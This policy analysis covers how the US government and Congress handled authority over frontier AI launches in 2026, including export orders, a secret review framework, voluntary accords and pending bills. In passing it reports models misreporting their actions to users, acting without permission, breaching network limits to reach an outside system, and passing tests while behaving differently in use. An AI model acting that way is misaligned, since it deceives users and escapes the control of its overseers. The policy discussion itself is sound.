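David Sacks, the President's former AI adviser, raised a different objection after the request to OpenAI. He warned that limiting access to the best American models departed from Trump's strategy of winning the AI race through innovation, and that "we deviate from that strategy at our peril". Axios reported at the time that two security evaluations had found that Chinese systems already matched the best American models on cybersecurity. If those findings are right, holding back an American model offers less protection and does more harm to the United States' position in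 the race.

A clearer procedure would not answer Sacks's complaint, which is about the restriction itself. He might like the result even less, since an agency with a permanent mandate to review models would probably intervene more often than officials who have to improvise. His record is mixed, however, because two weeks earlier he had defended the order against Anthropic as the result of the company's refusal to act.

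### One agency or several, with criteria or without

The number of agencies and the presence of public rules are separate questions. The table gives an example of each combination.

| | No published criteria or appeal | Published criteria and a way to respond |
|---|---|---|
| **One agency** | The June order to Anthropic, which Commerce issued without interagency review | A single review agency with written findings, deadlines and court review, as Rasser proposes |
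| **Several agencies** | The GPT-5.6 request, with two White House offices, Commerce and Treasury involved | Ordinary export licensing, in which BIS consults other departments, explains an intended denial and lets the applicant respond before the decision is final |

Because authority was divided, the senators had to send their questions to six officials. If one agency had held every relevant power on 12 June, Amodei would have dealt with one official instead of three, Anthropic would have had one set of conditions to meet, and companies would have known whom to approach before a launch. But that agency could still have sent the same letter that evening on the same evidence, and it could have treated OpenAI more gently than Anthropic without explaining why.

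If the agencies had kept their separate powers but agreed on a scale for jailbreak severity and a duty to show the developer their evidence, officials would have had to rate Amazon's finding on that scale before acting. One source told Axios that with such a framework the government might have avoided export controls altogether. Anthropic could still have faced questions from several agencies at once, but it could have cited the same published standard to each of them.

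Criteria would not be enough without people able to apply them. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026), Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, treats the evaluator and the legal authority as separate problems. He argues that the government resorts to unsuitable emergency tools when its testing body has no legal powers, and imposes penalties that no verified finding supports when it has powers but no credible tester. He would match the remedy to the risk. A narrow jailbreak might call for a patch and monitoring, and only an acute threat would justify an emergency order.

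Under his timetable, the agency would have 72 hours to check a claim of an urgent threat and could then impose a temporary order, with a full written decision due within 30 days. In June, this process would have given Anthropic an independent check of Amazon's claim and probably a narrower restriction, but the temporary order could have lasted longer than the actual controls did.

Officials can also misapply a statute that has criteria. Judge Rita Lin found that the Pentagon had not met the conditions in one of the procurement laws it used against Anthropic. Lutnick sent his June letter without putting the two models through the public process set out in the emerging-technology section he cited. In both cases, the written limits had little effect until someone outside the department could enforce them.

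Court review is slow even when it works well. Anthropic waited 17 days for Lin's preliminary injunction in the supply chain dispute, which is fast for a federal court. If it had sued the night it received Lutnick's letter and won as quickly, it would have got its models back only about a day sooner than it did. A company in that position needs an appeal that takes days, and the option of going to court if that appeal fails.

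## July to December 2026: new executive bodies and voluntary commitments

The White House finished its voluntary review process for frontier models by the 1 August 2026 deadline but kept the text private. Over the next four months, the administration signed a safety accord with six AI companies, set up two coordinating bodies and tightened its controls on advanced chips. None of these steps gave a federal body the power to approve or forbid the launch of an AI model.

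### The unpublished framework

President Trump's order of 2 June gave agencies 60 days to design a framework for reviewing models before launch. On 3 August a White House official said that the framework "was complete by the deadline", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The official would not say what it contained or when companies would start using it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. Semafor reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had planned meetings with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick shortly before the deadline.

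The June order classifies the tests of a model's cyber capabilities, but not the framework itself. The official told Axios that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Keeping the tests secret makes sense because detailed hacking benchmarks could help attackers, as Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out. The article adds that confidentiality about the whole process makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the government applies its rules consistently.

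On 4 August White House staff went through the framework with a group of companies. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller firms among those present. Which of them joined is less clear. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that Google also attended and that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. Campus Technology reported that, eight days after the meeting, no participant had publicly described a final agreement. The companies may have agreed at the meeting without signing anything, and the government has published no list of participants.

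Outsiders know the framework's contents only through unnamed people who attended the briefings. They told Axios that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define those capabilities or risks. The June order's only criterion is cyber capability. If the sources are right, a closed model with dangerous biological capabilities might now qualify, while an open-weight model that excels at hacking would not.

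The exclusion of open models is hard to justify on security grounds, because a developer cannot recall weights once it has published them. Nolan notes that the exclusion leaves out the Chinese open-weight models that worry US officials most, though a voluntary American process would have had little influence over their developers. Some people in the industry think the exclusion helps companies that publish their weights, because they face fewer obstacles. Others fear that customers will prefer closed models that look government-approved.

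Under the reported terms, the government can examine a model for up to 30 days, keeping it in a high-security environment and logging everyone who uses it. Officials asked companies to submit models that are nearly ready to launch, which lets testers examine something close to the final product. But a serious problem found that late is more likely to delay the launch than one found months earlier. "Employees" would also have limited access during the review. Nolan takes this to mean the developer's own staff, who could then lose the use of their best model for a month.

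According to Axios, various administration officials run the review, rather than a single office. Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides what counts as a covered model, but it is not publicly known who tells a company that its review is over or who settles disagreements between reviewers. OpenAI faced the same difficulty in June.

People who disagree about regulation made similar complaints about the secrecy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable AI rules, said a rulebook known only to tech companies "doesn't work". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which wants fewer controls, told Nolan that the administration was creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Officials are not publicly known to have delayed a launch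 under the framework, though such a case would strengthen Thierer's charge.

The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and it does not appear to have been published since. Neither the government nor a developer has to publish the result of a review or disclose that one took place. No model is publicly known to have received the "covered frontier model" label.

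### GPT-6 Astra and the launches after July

Google said on 21 July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before launch, but the framework did not exist yet. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, launched in early September, is the clearest case of a review after the framework was complete. Altman confirmed that the administration had reviewed the model and said the process was voluntary, "but we of course did it" (Axios' *AI+ Government*). He also called it a "productive process" (Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026).

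OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity risk, one level above GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) states that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore planned to give the general public a version with safeguards that might also block some legitimate work, and to limit the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

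Fortune (2026) reports that the testers included the US government and companies in OpenAI's trusted access programme for cybersecurity. OpenAI said they were responsible for protecting critical infrastructure, but it declined to name them.

OpenAI appears to have set these limits itself. It announced them as safeguards required by its own risk rating, and no public account describes a federal request like the one over GPT-5.6 in June. The limits also had a commercial cost, because OpenAI was counting on defensive cybersecurity sales as an important source of revenue.

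The government may still have influenced the release, because the June order allows officials to help choose a developer's trusted partners and OpenAI did not say whether they had done so for Astra. OpenAI volunteered for a review before the launch, but it is not public how long the review lasted, what the testers found or whether OpenAI changed the model as a result.

Even less is known about Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, launched on 1 September, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, announced on 30 September. Developers do not have to disclose a review, so the government may have reviewed these models even if the companies have not said so. Lutnick did say on 2 September that the administration now trusted Anthropic. "They've done what we asked," he said in Axios' *Lutnick* (2026). "They're back on the right side." He was describing the administration's relationship with the company, not a finding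 about a model.

Later in September, OpenAI voluntarily held back GPT-6.1 Astra, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the BBC that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the model was not always honest with users about what it had or had not done, and sometimes acted without their permission.

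The federal framework might not have caught these faults. The June order's threshold is based on how well a model can attack computer systems, and a model can mislead its users without being unusually good at hacking. OpenAI could apply a broader standard because it owned the model and needed no legal authority to keep it private. For the same reason, it could relax that standard later without anyone's approval, and its decision did not bind its competitors.

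OpenAI was acting under outside pressure. It had just suspended training of its most powerful models after a different model exploited a flaw in network settings to reach an outside chatbot. Florida had asked a court for a preliminary injunction against the company, and the state's attorney general said the demands included a bar on developing new models without additional safeguards. No federal agency has the power to impose such a bar.

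### The White House accord of 29 September

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, usually known as the White House accord. Israel National News' *Tech giants sign AI safety agreement backed by Trump* names Greg Brockman as OpenAI's signatory, while Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) names Altman.

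Each company promised to:

- set up internal cybersecurity controls for its models;
- assign an internal team to check that monitoring and other safeguards work;
- have an outside organisation assess them independently;
- give an independent committee of its board the job of reviewing the assessments and making sure the company fixes any problems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it places few legal obligations on the companies. They choose their own evaluators, decide whether to publish the results and face no stated penalty for breaking their commitments, according to Business Today's *Trump's AI push*. The accord also gives federal officials no role in the process. If an evaluator finds a serious flaw a week before a launch, the board committee must ensure that the company addresses it, but nobody outside the company can delay the launch.

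Outside evaluation also has technical limits, because a model can behave well in a test and differently in ordinary use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is "very difficult" to learn much from test results about settings that were not tested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said the problem grows when evaluators test groups of AI agents working together instead of single models. NPR adds that evaluators have less power than the companies they assess and may have conflicts of interest. A government agency would face the same technical limits, but the developer would not choose who does the evaluation.

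The accord could have some legal force indirectly. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might argue that a company misled its customers if it advertised an independent assessment that never took place. Such a case would punish the false statement after the fact, without giving the FTC a say over the launch.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days after the signing, Trump announced a task force on AI, a technology he had begun to call "super intelligence". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, the Pentagon's chief technology officer Emil Michael and federal personnel director Scott Kupor among the other members. Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Bessent.

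The force is meant to coordinate the federal effort to keep the United States ahead in AI, and to consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies. It answers to Trump and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles. Its report is due after 120 days, which would be 1 February 2027 if counted from the announcement.

The force has no power of its own over private companies. Clayton can call a meeting or recommend an order to the President, but an agency with statutory power would have to issue the order. Ferguson and Bessent add no powers to the force, because the FTC's authority stays with the commission and the Treasury's with its secretary.

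Tensions between Commerce and the White House technology office had surfaced a month earlier at a G20 summit, according to Axios' *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (2026). As a single group that reports to the President, the force could still spare developers the conflicting conditions that Anthropic faced in June. But Congress had already created the National Cyber Director's office to coordinate cyber policy, and the August framework has its own group of reviewers. Trump does not appear to have said whose view prevails if either disagrees with Clayton.

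Two members, Michael and Bessent, took part in the government's disputes with Anthropic earlier in the year. They know the issues well, but a company that believes officials treated it unfairly may not see them as neutral.

### The Justice Department task force

The Justice Department set up its own Super Intelligence Task Force in a memorandum dated 13 October and announced it on 5 November. The co-chairs are the Associate Attorney General and an Associate Deputy Attorney General, and the members include the FBI and the department's National Security Division. The National Law Review describes six functions:

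- organising the department's criminal and civil enforcement on AI;
- keeping its offices' investigations from getting in each other's way;
- recommending enforcement priorities;
- acting as the main contact for Clayton's force and other agencies;
- coordinating the department's own civil lawsuits on AI, including the work of an earlier task force announced in January;
- writing guidance on prosecutions and corporate compliance, and advising on legislation.

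When the task force asks, prosecutors should notify it before they open an AI investigation and again before they seek charges or finalise a settlement. The memorandum does not appear to require the task force's approval. According to the National Law Review, the extra step could still slow cases and give defence lawyers another place to argue for their clients.

These functions concern crimes and lawsuits, so the task force has no basis for delaying a model's launch if the developer has broken no law. Its compliance guidance could still influence developers, because following it would put a company in a better position if prosecutors later investigated.

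### The Federal Trade Commission inquiry

An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. According to Axios, the inquiry had been under way for weeks, so it began before the companies signed the White House accord on 29 September.

The FTC has stronger legal powers than either task force, since it can demand documents and testimony and sue companies that mislead their customers. Such cases usually take months or years, and a developer can keep launching models in the meantime. The FTC has not published its questions or an end date, so whether the inquiry concerns launches is unknown.

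Ferguson leads the FTC, which is investigating the companies, and also sits on a task force that is supposed to consult them and promote American leadership in AI. Holding both roles might help the FTC share what it learns, but it could also make the companies wonder whether an answer they give to one body will reach the other.

### Renting chips and using models

On 16 November Commerce issued an interim rule on AI chips. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the rule addresses the gap that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips through data centres abroad. An interim rule is a public regulation that can take effect before the agency settles on a final version. Unlike an "is informed" letter, it applies to everyone it describes.

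A Chinese laboratory that rents chips in Malaysia and a Berlin bank that uses Fable 5 both work remotely on hardware they do not own, but export law treats their suppliers differently. The chips in Malaysia were physically exported, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could regulate the export before anyone rented them, for example by licensing a sale on condition that the data centre turned away certain customers. In the bank's case, BIS first has to show that there is an export, a point lawyers disputed in June.

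If the laboratory rents thousands of chips for several months, it can train its own model, copy the weights to China and keep using them after the rental ends. The bank keeps only the answers it has saved when its subscription ends.

Chip controls are also easier to enforce. Training a frontier model takes a lot of expensive computing power, so a data centre has relatively few such customers and good reason to know who they are. A control on large rentals can therefore target a few Chinese developers, whereas Anthropic had no reliable way to sort Fable 5's users by nationality.

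The comparison is closer when the chips never leave the United States. If a foreign company rents chips in Virginia, BIS has no earlier hardware export to attach conditions to, just as it had none when Anthropic served its model from American data centres. The Remote Access Security Act would cover such rentals if enacted. The November rule suggests that Commerce believes it can restrict some remote use under existing law, but it does not settle whether Commerce can restrict the use of a model.

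A week later Commerce added the data centre company Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian firms to the Entity List, its list of foreign organisations that face special licence requirements. Megaspeed had been accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Yet licensing records cited by Lau and colleagues show that by 11 May Commerce had cleared nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for direct sale to Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent, though none had shipped by then. A month later the department required a licence before a British hospital could use Fable 5. Commerce has not published a policy that explains both decisions, though there may be good reasons to treat chips and models differently.

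No second export order on a model appears to have become public since June. Commerce could have sent one privately, though an order that cut off a popular model would be hard to hide.

### Who could stop a launch by December

The table sets out what each step added.

| Step | Who runs it | What it can do | Deadline | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August framework | Various officials; the NSA director decides which models are covered | Examine a model before launch if the developer agrees | Up to 30 days per review | Voluntary |
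| White House accord | The six companies | Check their own safeguards and hire outside evaluators | None known | Voluntary, with no stated penalty |
| Super Intelligence Force | Clayton, reporting to Trump and Wiles | Coordinate agencies and advise the President | Report after 120 days | No power over companies |
| Justice Department task force | Two senior department officials | Coordinate investigations and lawsuits; write guidance | None known | Internal to the department; prosecutions need another law |
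| FTC inquiry | The FTC | Demand evidence; sue over unfair or deceptive practices | None known | Binding, but with no power to approve launches |
| November chip rule | BIS | Restrict the rental of advanced chips abroad | In effect as an interim rule | Binding on those it covers |

The framework comes closest to assigning authority over launches, because it gives officials a regular chance to examine a model before release. They can ask for changes but cannot require them. The two task forces coordinate agencies that keep their existing powers, and the accord leaves the launch decision with the developer. The FTC inquiry and the chip rule rest on binding law, but neither makes anyone responsible for deciding whether a model is safe to launch.

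If a company had told the White House in December about a new jailbreak in a model already on sale, officials would have had more people to turn to than in June. The developer's outside evaluator could have checked the claim, and Clayton could have brought the agencies together. The August framework would have helped little because it deals with models before launch. If the developer had then refused to withdraw the model, the fastest way to compel it would still have been an export letter from Commerce. No public rule adopted since June requires Lutnick to consult the Super Intelligence Force before sending such a letter, to publish his reasons or to give the company a hearing.

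## Bills in Congress and who would decide under each

By early December 2026 Congress had not given any federal body authority over AI launches, but several members had proposed doing so. The most detailed proposal, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". It would also bar other federal officials, including the President, from restricting models on that ground in any other way. Rival proposals would give the main role to the Department of Homeland Security, a new agency or the government's standards institute. Democrats won both chambers in November's elections, but Trump can veto any bill they pass.

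### Developers covered, audits and incident reports

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with four co-sponsors (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Obernolte and co-sponsor Scott Franklin had signed the June letter asking Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to explain his powers over Fable 5.

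The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure as in President Biden's 2023 order. A developer's duties increase with its size, which is measured over three years and includes its affiliates.

| Developer | Size | Main duties added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained a frontier model or begun to | Publish a report on each new model by the time it launches; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
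| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly independent audit; register with Commerce |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a government-licensed verifier, who reports at least every six months |

The yearly auditor would check whether a company has followed its own safety framework, and the licensed verifier would judge whether that framework is good enough. Under the bill, a framework is good enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier who finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the verifiers and write the detailed rules. Companies that break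 these rules would face fines of up to $1 million a day.

The Under Secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing power, the law could fail to cover some dangerous models, and only Congress could extend it to them.

Critical safety incidents include unauthorised access to a model's weights, loss of control over a model, harm from a catastrophic risk and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. A jailbreak is not on the list, so a developer would have to report it only if it led to one of these incidents.

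None of these duties requires government approval before a launch. *Check Before Launch*, a paper from the centrist think tank Third Way, argues for mandatory vetting and warns that clearance means little if it depends on a developer's relationship with the White House.

### The Commerce Secretary's emergency order

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come about in one of three ways:

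- the model gives help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- it carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- it escapes the control of its developer or user.

The risk is imminent if it is "present or impending". This wording could cause disputes, because a risk can exist today even if the harm is years away. A Secretary who read "present" that way could act much earlier than one who waited for signs of an attack.

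The Secretary would normally begin with a provisional order, which would require only a preliminary determination that the risk exists. He would first have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem and be heard, unless he explained in writing why the danger was too urgent to wait. The order would have to describe the risk and the restrictions, set a timeline for compliance and state what would end the restrictions. It would lapse after 45 days at most.

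The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. He must share the information he relied on and show that adequate evidence supports the order. He or an officer he appoints conducts the hearing, so the department that issued the order also judges it.

To continue the restrictions, the Secretary must issue a final order with a written finding that includes the facts and his main reasons. If Commerce has published methods for judging such risks, its staff must apply them and attach the result. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but does not need her agreement.

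The federal district court in Washington could set aside a final order that was arbitrary or unlawful, and the D.C. Circuit would hear any appeal. Before a final order, courts could review a provisional order only on a claim that the emergency power itself, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the Act, is unconstitutional. A developer that ignored an order would face fines of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke one could go to prison for up to ten years.

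The ban on other routes applies to any federal action that limits a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Such an action would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue. The ban could even cover a request like the one to OpenAI if officials made it because of such a risk, although a court ruling that a request is unenforceable would change little. Officials who restricted a model because it might be diverted to a foreign military, as Lutnick reportedly did in June, could argue that the ban did not cover their action and that export law still applied.

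### From the June draft to the November revision

The bill began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June. The draft also covered education, jobs and research. It would have written Commerce's testing centre, CAISI, into law with $100 million a year for three years, several times its current budget. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was sceptical of imposing strict requirements on companies.

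The draft's *Section-by-Section Summary*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, lists no emergency order. The draft gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident and, for three years, overrides state laws that specifically target AI model development. In July the sponsors cut the reporting time to 72 hours, added the emergency order and put the new Under Secretary in charge of licensing verifiers. They also narrowed the override of state law to three subjects (risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports) but removed its three-year limit.

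On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a further revision, which would replace the override with "floor preemption", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Federal rules would become a minimum, and stricter state laws would remain in force. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that the revision would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him. She has not published the full text, so it is unclear whether the emergency order would change.

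### The main alternatives

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. It would require companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue from very large AI systems to be able to cut off users and shut the systems down. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026) describes a power to slow or stop a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is narrower and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security act only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred.

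The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would go furthest. It would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists to protect the public, according to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring. The signs of superintelligence it lists include the ability to speed up AI research, break into secured systems and keep running when a person tries to shut the system down. The bill's reach depends heavily on how many of these signs a model must show, because current models already help with AI research and find ways into computer systems.

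Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, published *A Framework for America's AI Future* in July 2026. Crowell & Moring report that it proposes a SAFE AI Act, under which NIST would lead in testing and verifying models. The act would also prohibit software designed to bypass AI safety controls. Depending on its exceptions, this ban could restrict tools that security researchers use to find jailbreaks before criminals do.

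Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of another bill in November. Who would decide under that bill cannot be settled until they turn the outline into legal text.

| Proposal | Who decides | Trigger | Procedure | Review | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | Provisional order for up to 45 days, then renewable 90-day orders | Hearing at Commerce; district court after a final order | Introduced; no full text of the November revision |
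| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security, through the cybersecurity agency CISA | A covered incident that has already occurred | Proportionate order after consulting Commerce and the intelligence director; no time limit | Petition to Homeland Security within 48 hours; D.C. Circuit within 60 days | Introduced |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress through the ban, then a new agency | Superintelligence, or advanced development before the agency exists | Ban and pause | None described by Crowell & Moring | Introduced in both chambers |
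| Warner's SAFE AI Act | NIST, for testing | No trigger for stopping a launch described by Crowell & Moring | Testing and verification | None described by Crowell & Moring | Proposed in a published framework |
| Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer | Not settled in bill text | Not settled in bill text | Not settled in bill text | Not settled in bill text | Outline only |

### The facts of 12 June under two of the bills

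On 12 June officials had Amazon's report of a jailbreak that had produced code to exploit one software flaw. They also suspected Chinese access to an earlier Mythos model. Assuming that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 passed the computing threshold, Lutnick could have issued a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act only if he determined that Anthropic's launch presented an imminent catastrophic risk.

The most relevant risk would have been help with a cyber weapon, a term the bill does not define. One working exploit for a minor flaw would cause far less than a billion dollars in damage. Lutnick would have needed evidence that the same jailbreak could unlock the model's stronger hacking abilities, and that someone could use them against a target such as a hospital network or payment system. The government has published no such evidence. Chinese access would not have been enough either, unless officials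 could connect it to one of the three ways the bill says a catastrophe could occur.

Anthropic would have relied on its finding that rival models could do the same work. The bill is unclear on whether that would be enough. It covers only help that is "not publicly available", and anyone could use OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But a separate exception for public information applies only to information available from a source other than a foundation model, the bill's term for a general-purpose AI model. Lutnick could argue from this exception that Congress did not want one company's model to excuse another's. Anthropic would have a stronger argument about flaws that security researchers had already published.

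Lutnick would also have had to give notice or explain in writing why he could not. The bill sets no minimum notice period, so he might have claimed that the 90-minute demand was enough. Anthropic could have replied that this gave it no real opportunity to fix the problem. But Lutnick himself would have decided whether the danger was too urgent to allow more time.

An order issued on 12 June would have had these deadlines:

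- **15 June:** Lutnick sends Congress the order and his preliminary reasons.
- **22 June:** last day for Anthropic to ask for a hearing.
- **22 July:** last day for Lutnick to decide, if Anthropic waited until 22 June to apply.
- **27 July:** the order lapses unless he has replaced it with a final order.

The actual controls lasted 18 days. Under the FRONTIER Act, they could have lasted 45 days before any court could examine the evidence, and Lutnick would not have had to publish the provisional order. Anthropic would still have been better off in one respect, because the order would have stated the conditions for lifting it, whereas in June different officials described different conditions. Lutnick could also have limited particular uses or users without arguing that online access is an export.

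The Kill Switch Act probably would not have allowed an order. The incidents it covers include unintended conduct by an AI system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage, interference with a lawful shutdown, and a system hiding its actions from monitoring. Nothing in Amazon's report fits these descriptions. The bill also covers loss of control, which includes a system changing its safety restrictions without permission. Officials might have argued that a jailbreak counts as such a change, but Amazon's researchers got around the restrictions themselves, and the bill excludes incidents during structured testing.

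If Homeland Security had issued an order anyway, Anthropic could have petitioned by 14 June, and the department would have had five days to answer. The bill would treat silence as a refusal. Anthropic could also have gone to the D.C. Circuit without waiting weeks for a final order. The bill would give developers faster access to a court than the FRONTIER Act, but officials would have to wait until something had gone wrong before acting.

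### State frontier laws and preemption

California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) have passed their own laws on frontier developers. These laws cover many of the same subjects as the FRONTIER Act, such as disclosing catastrophic risks and reporting incidents. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the July bill names all three as targets of the bill's preemption clause. The law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) had concluded that the broader June clause could also displace them.

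The July clause would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in the bill's three subject areas. The sponsors' summary suggests the clause covers laws already in force, but a state could argue that "new" means only duties created after the federal law. The clause would not affect laws that apply to everyone, rules for businesses that use AI, protections for children or states' own purchasing rules.

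The clause would also bar states from requiring their own safety approval before a launch, because the bill counts such a requirement as a form of outside verification. If the November revision keeps that definition, a strict state approval requirement might survive because it is more protective than the federal minimum. A developer could then need a state's approval to launch, even though no federal agency could require approval.

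Industry groups want a single set of national rules. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), said at a debate on 1 December that "the real question is do you have a harmonized national approach or not", according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. He warned that conflicting requirements burden small businesses most. That is a better argument against state AI laws in general than against frontier laws, which target developers of the largest models. CCIA also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster AI adoption, and Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions.

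On 16 June, 203 state legislators (104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent) asked Congress to remove the preemption clause from the draft (Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan*, 2026). They warned that technology companies would use the clause in court to strike down state measures. One of the signers, the Utah Republican Doug Fiefia, had written a frontier AI bill that the White House called "unfixable" in a letter to the state's Senate leader. The bill died in the state Senate, and in June Fiefia unseated a state senator (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

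At the December debate, Fiefia attacked the three-year preemption clause, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI". That clause comes from the June draft, and the July version sets no end date for preemption. Fiefia also said that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states deal with matters such as fraud and children's safety. The July bill divides the work in much the same way, so he may object more to the lack of an end date than to the bill's scope.

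In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the June draft the best federal safety framework proposed so far, but thought it was harmful on balance because of its sweeping preemption. A federal minimum would largely meet that objection, but it would be necessary to determine which state laws count as stricter. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide. For example, a state might require incident reports within 24 hours, but only from the three largest developers, making its law stricter than the federal one on timing and weaker on coverage. Unless Congress explains how to compare them, courts would have to decide case by case.

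At the same debate, Alan Butler of the privacy group EPIC proposed that Congress match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve direct conflicts. Companies might then get nearly uniform rules, but at the strictest level any state had chosen.

The administration has acted on state AI laws without waiting for Congress. On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission voted to seek comment on a statement that federal law can implicitly preempt conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law.

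### What the companies have asked for

On 2 June, the day Trump signed the order on voluntary review, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) set out a blueprint for a federal framework. That month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed giving the federal government the power to block deployment. OpenAI called for mandatory national rules in September, and later that month both companies signed the voluntary White House accord.

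A power to block deployment could mean that the government must approve every launch, or that it can block launches in exceptional cases. The FRONTIER Act would allow the Secretary to issue only emergency orders, either before or after a launch. A company that supports federal rules in general is not necessarily committed to a particular test, a short deadline for appeals or stricter state laws.

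The companies would benefit from some limits on the government. After the events of June, a law that forced Commerce to give reasons and hold a hearing would help Anthropic, and OpenAI could point to a published standard if officials asked it to delay another model. Large developers can also afford audits more easily than new competitors can, although the bill's heaviest duties fall on the developers that spend the most.

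### What the Democratic majorities can change

Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats when the new Congress meets in January. Bills that have not become law by then expire, so their sponsors will have to introduce them again. H.R. 9925 was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

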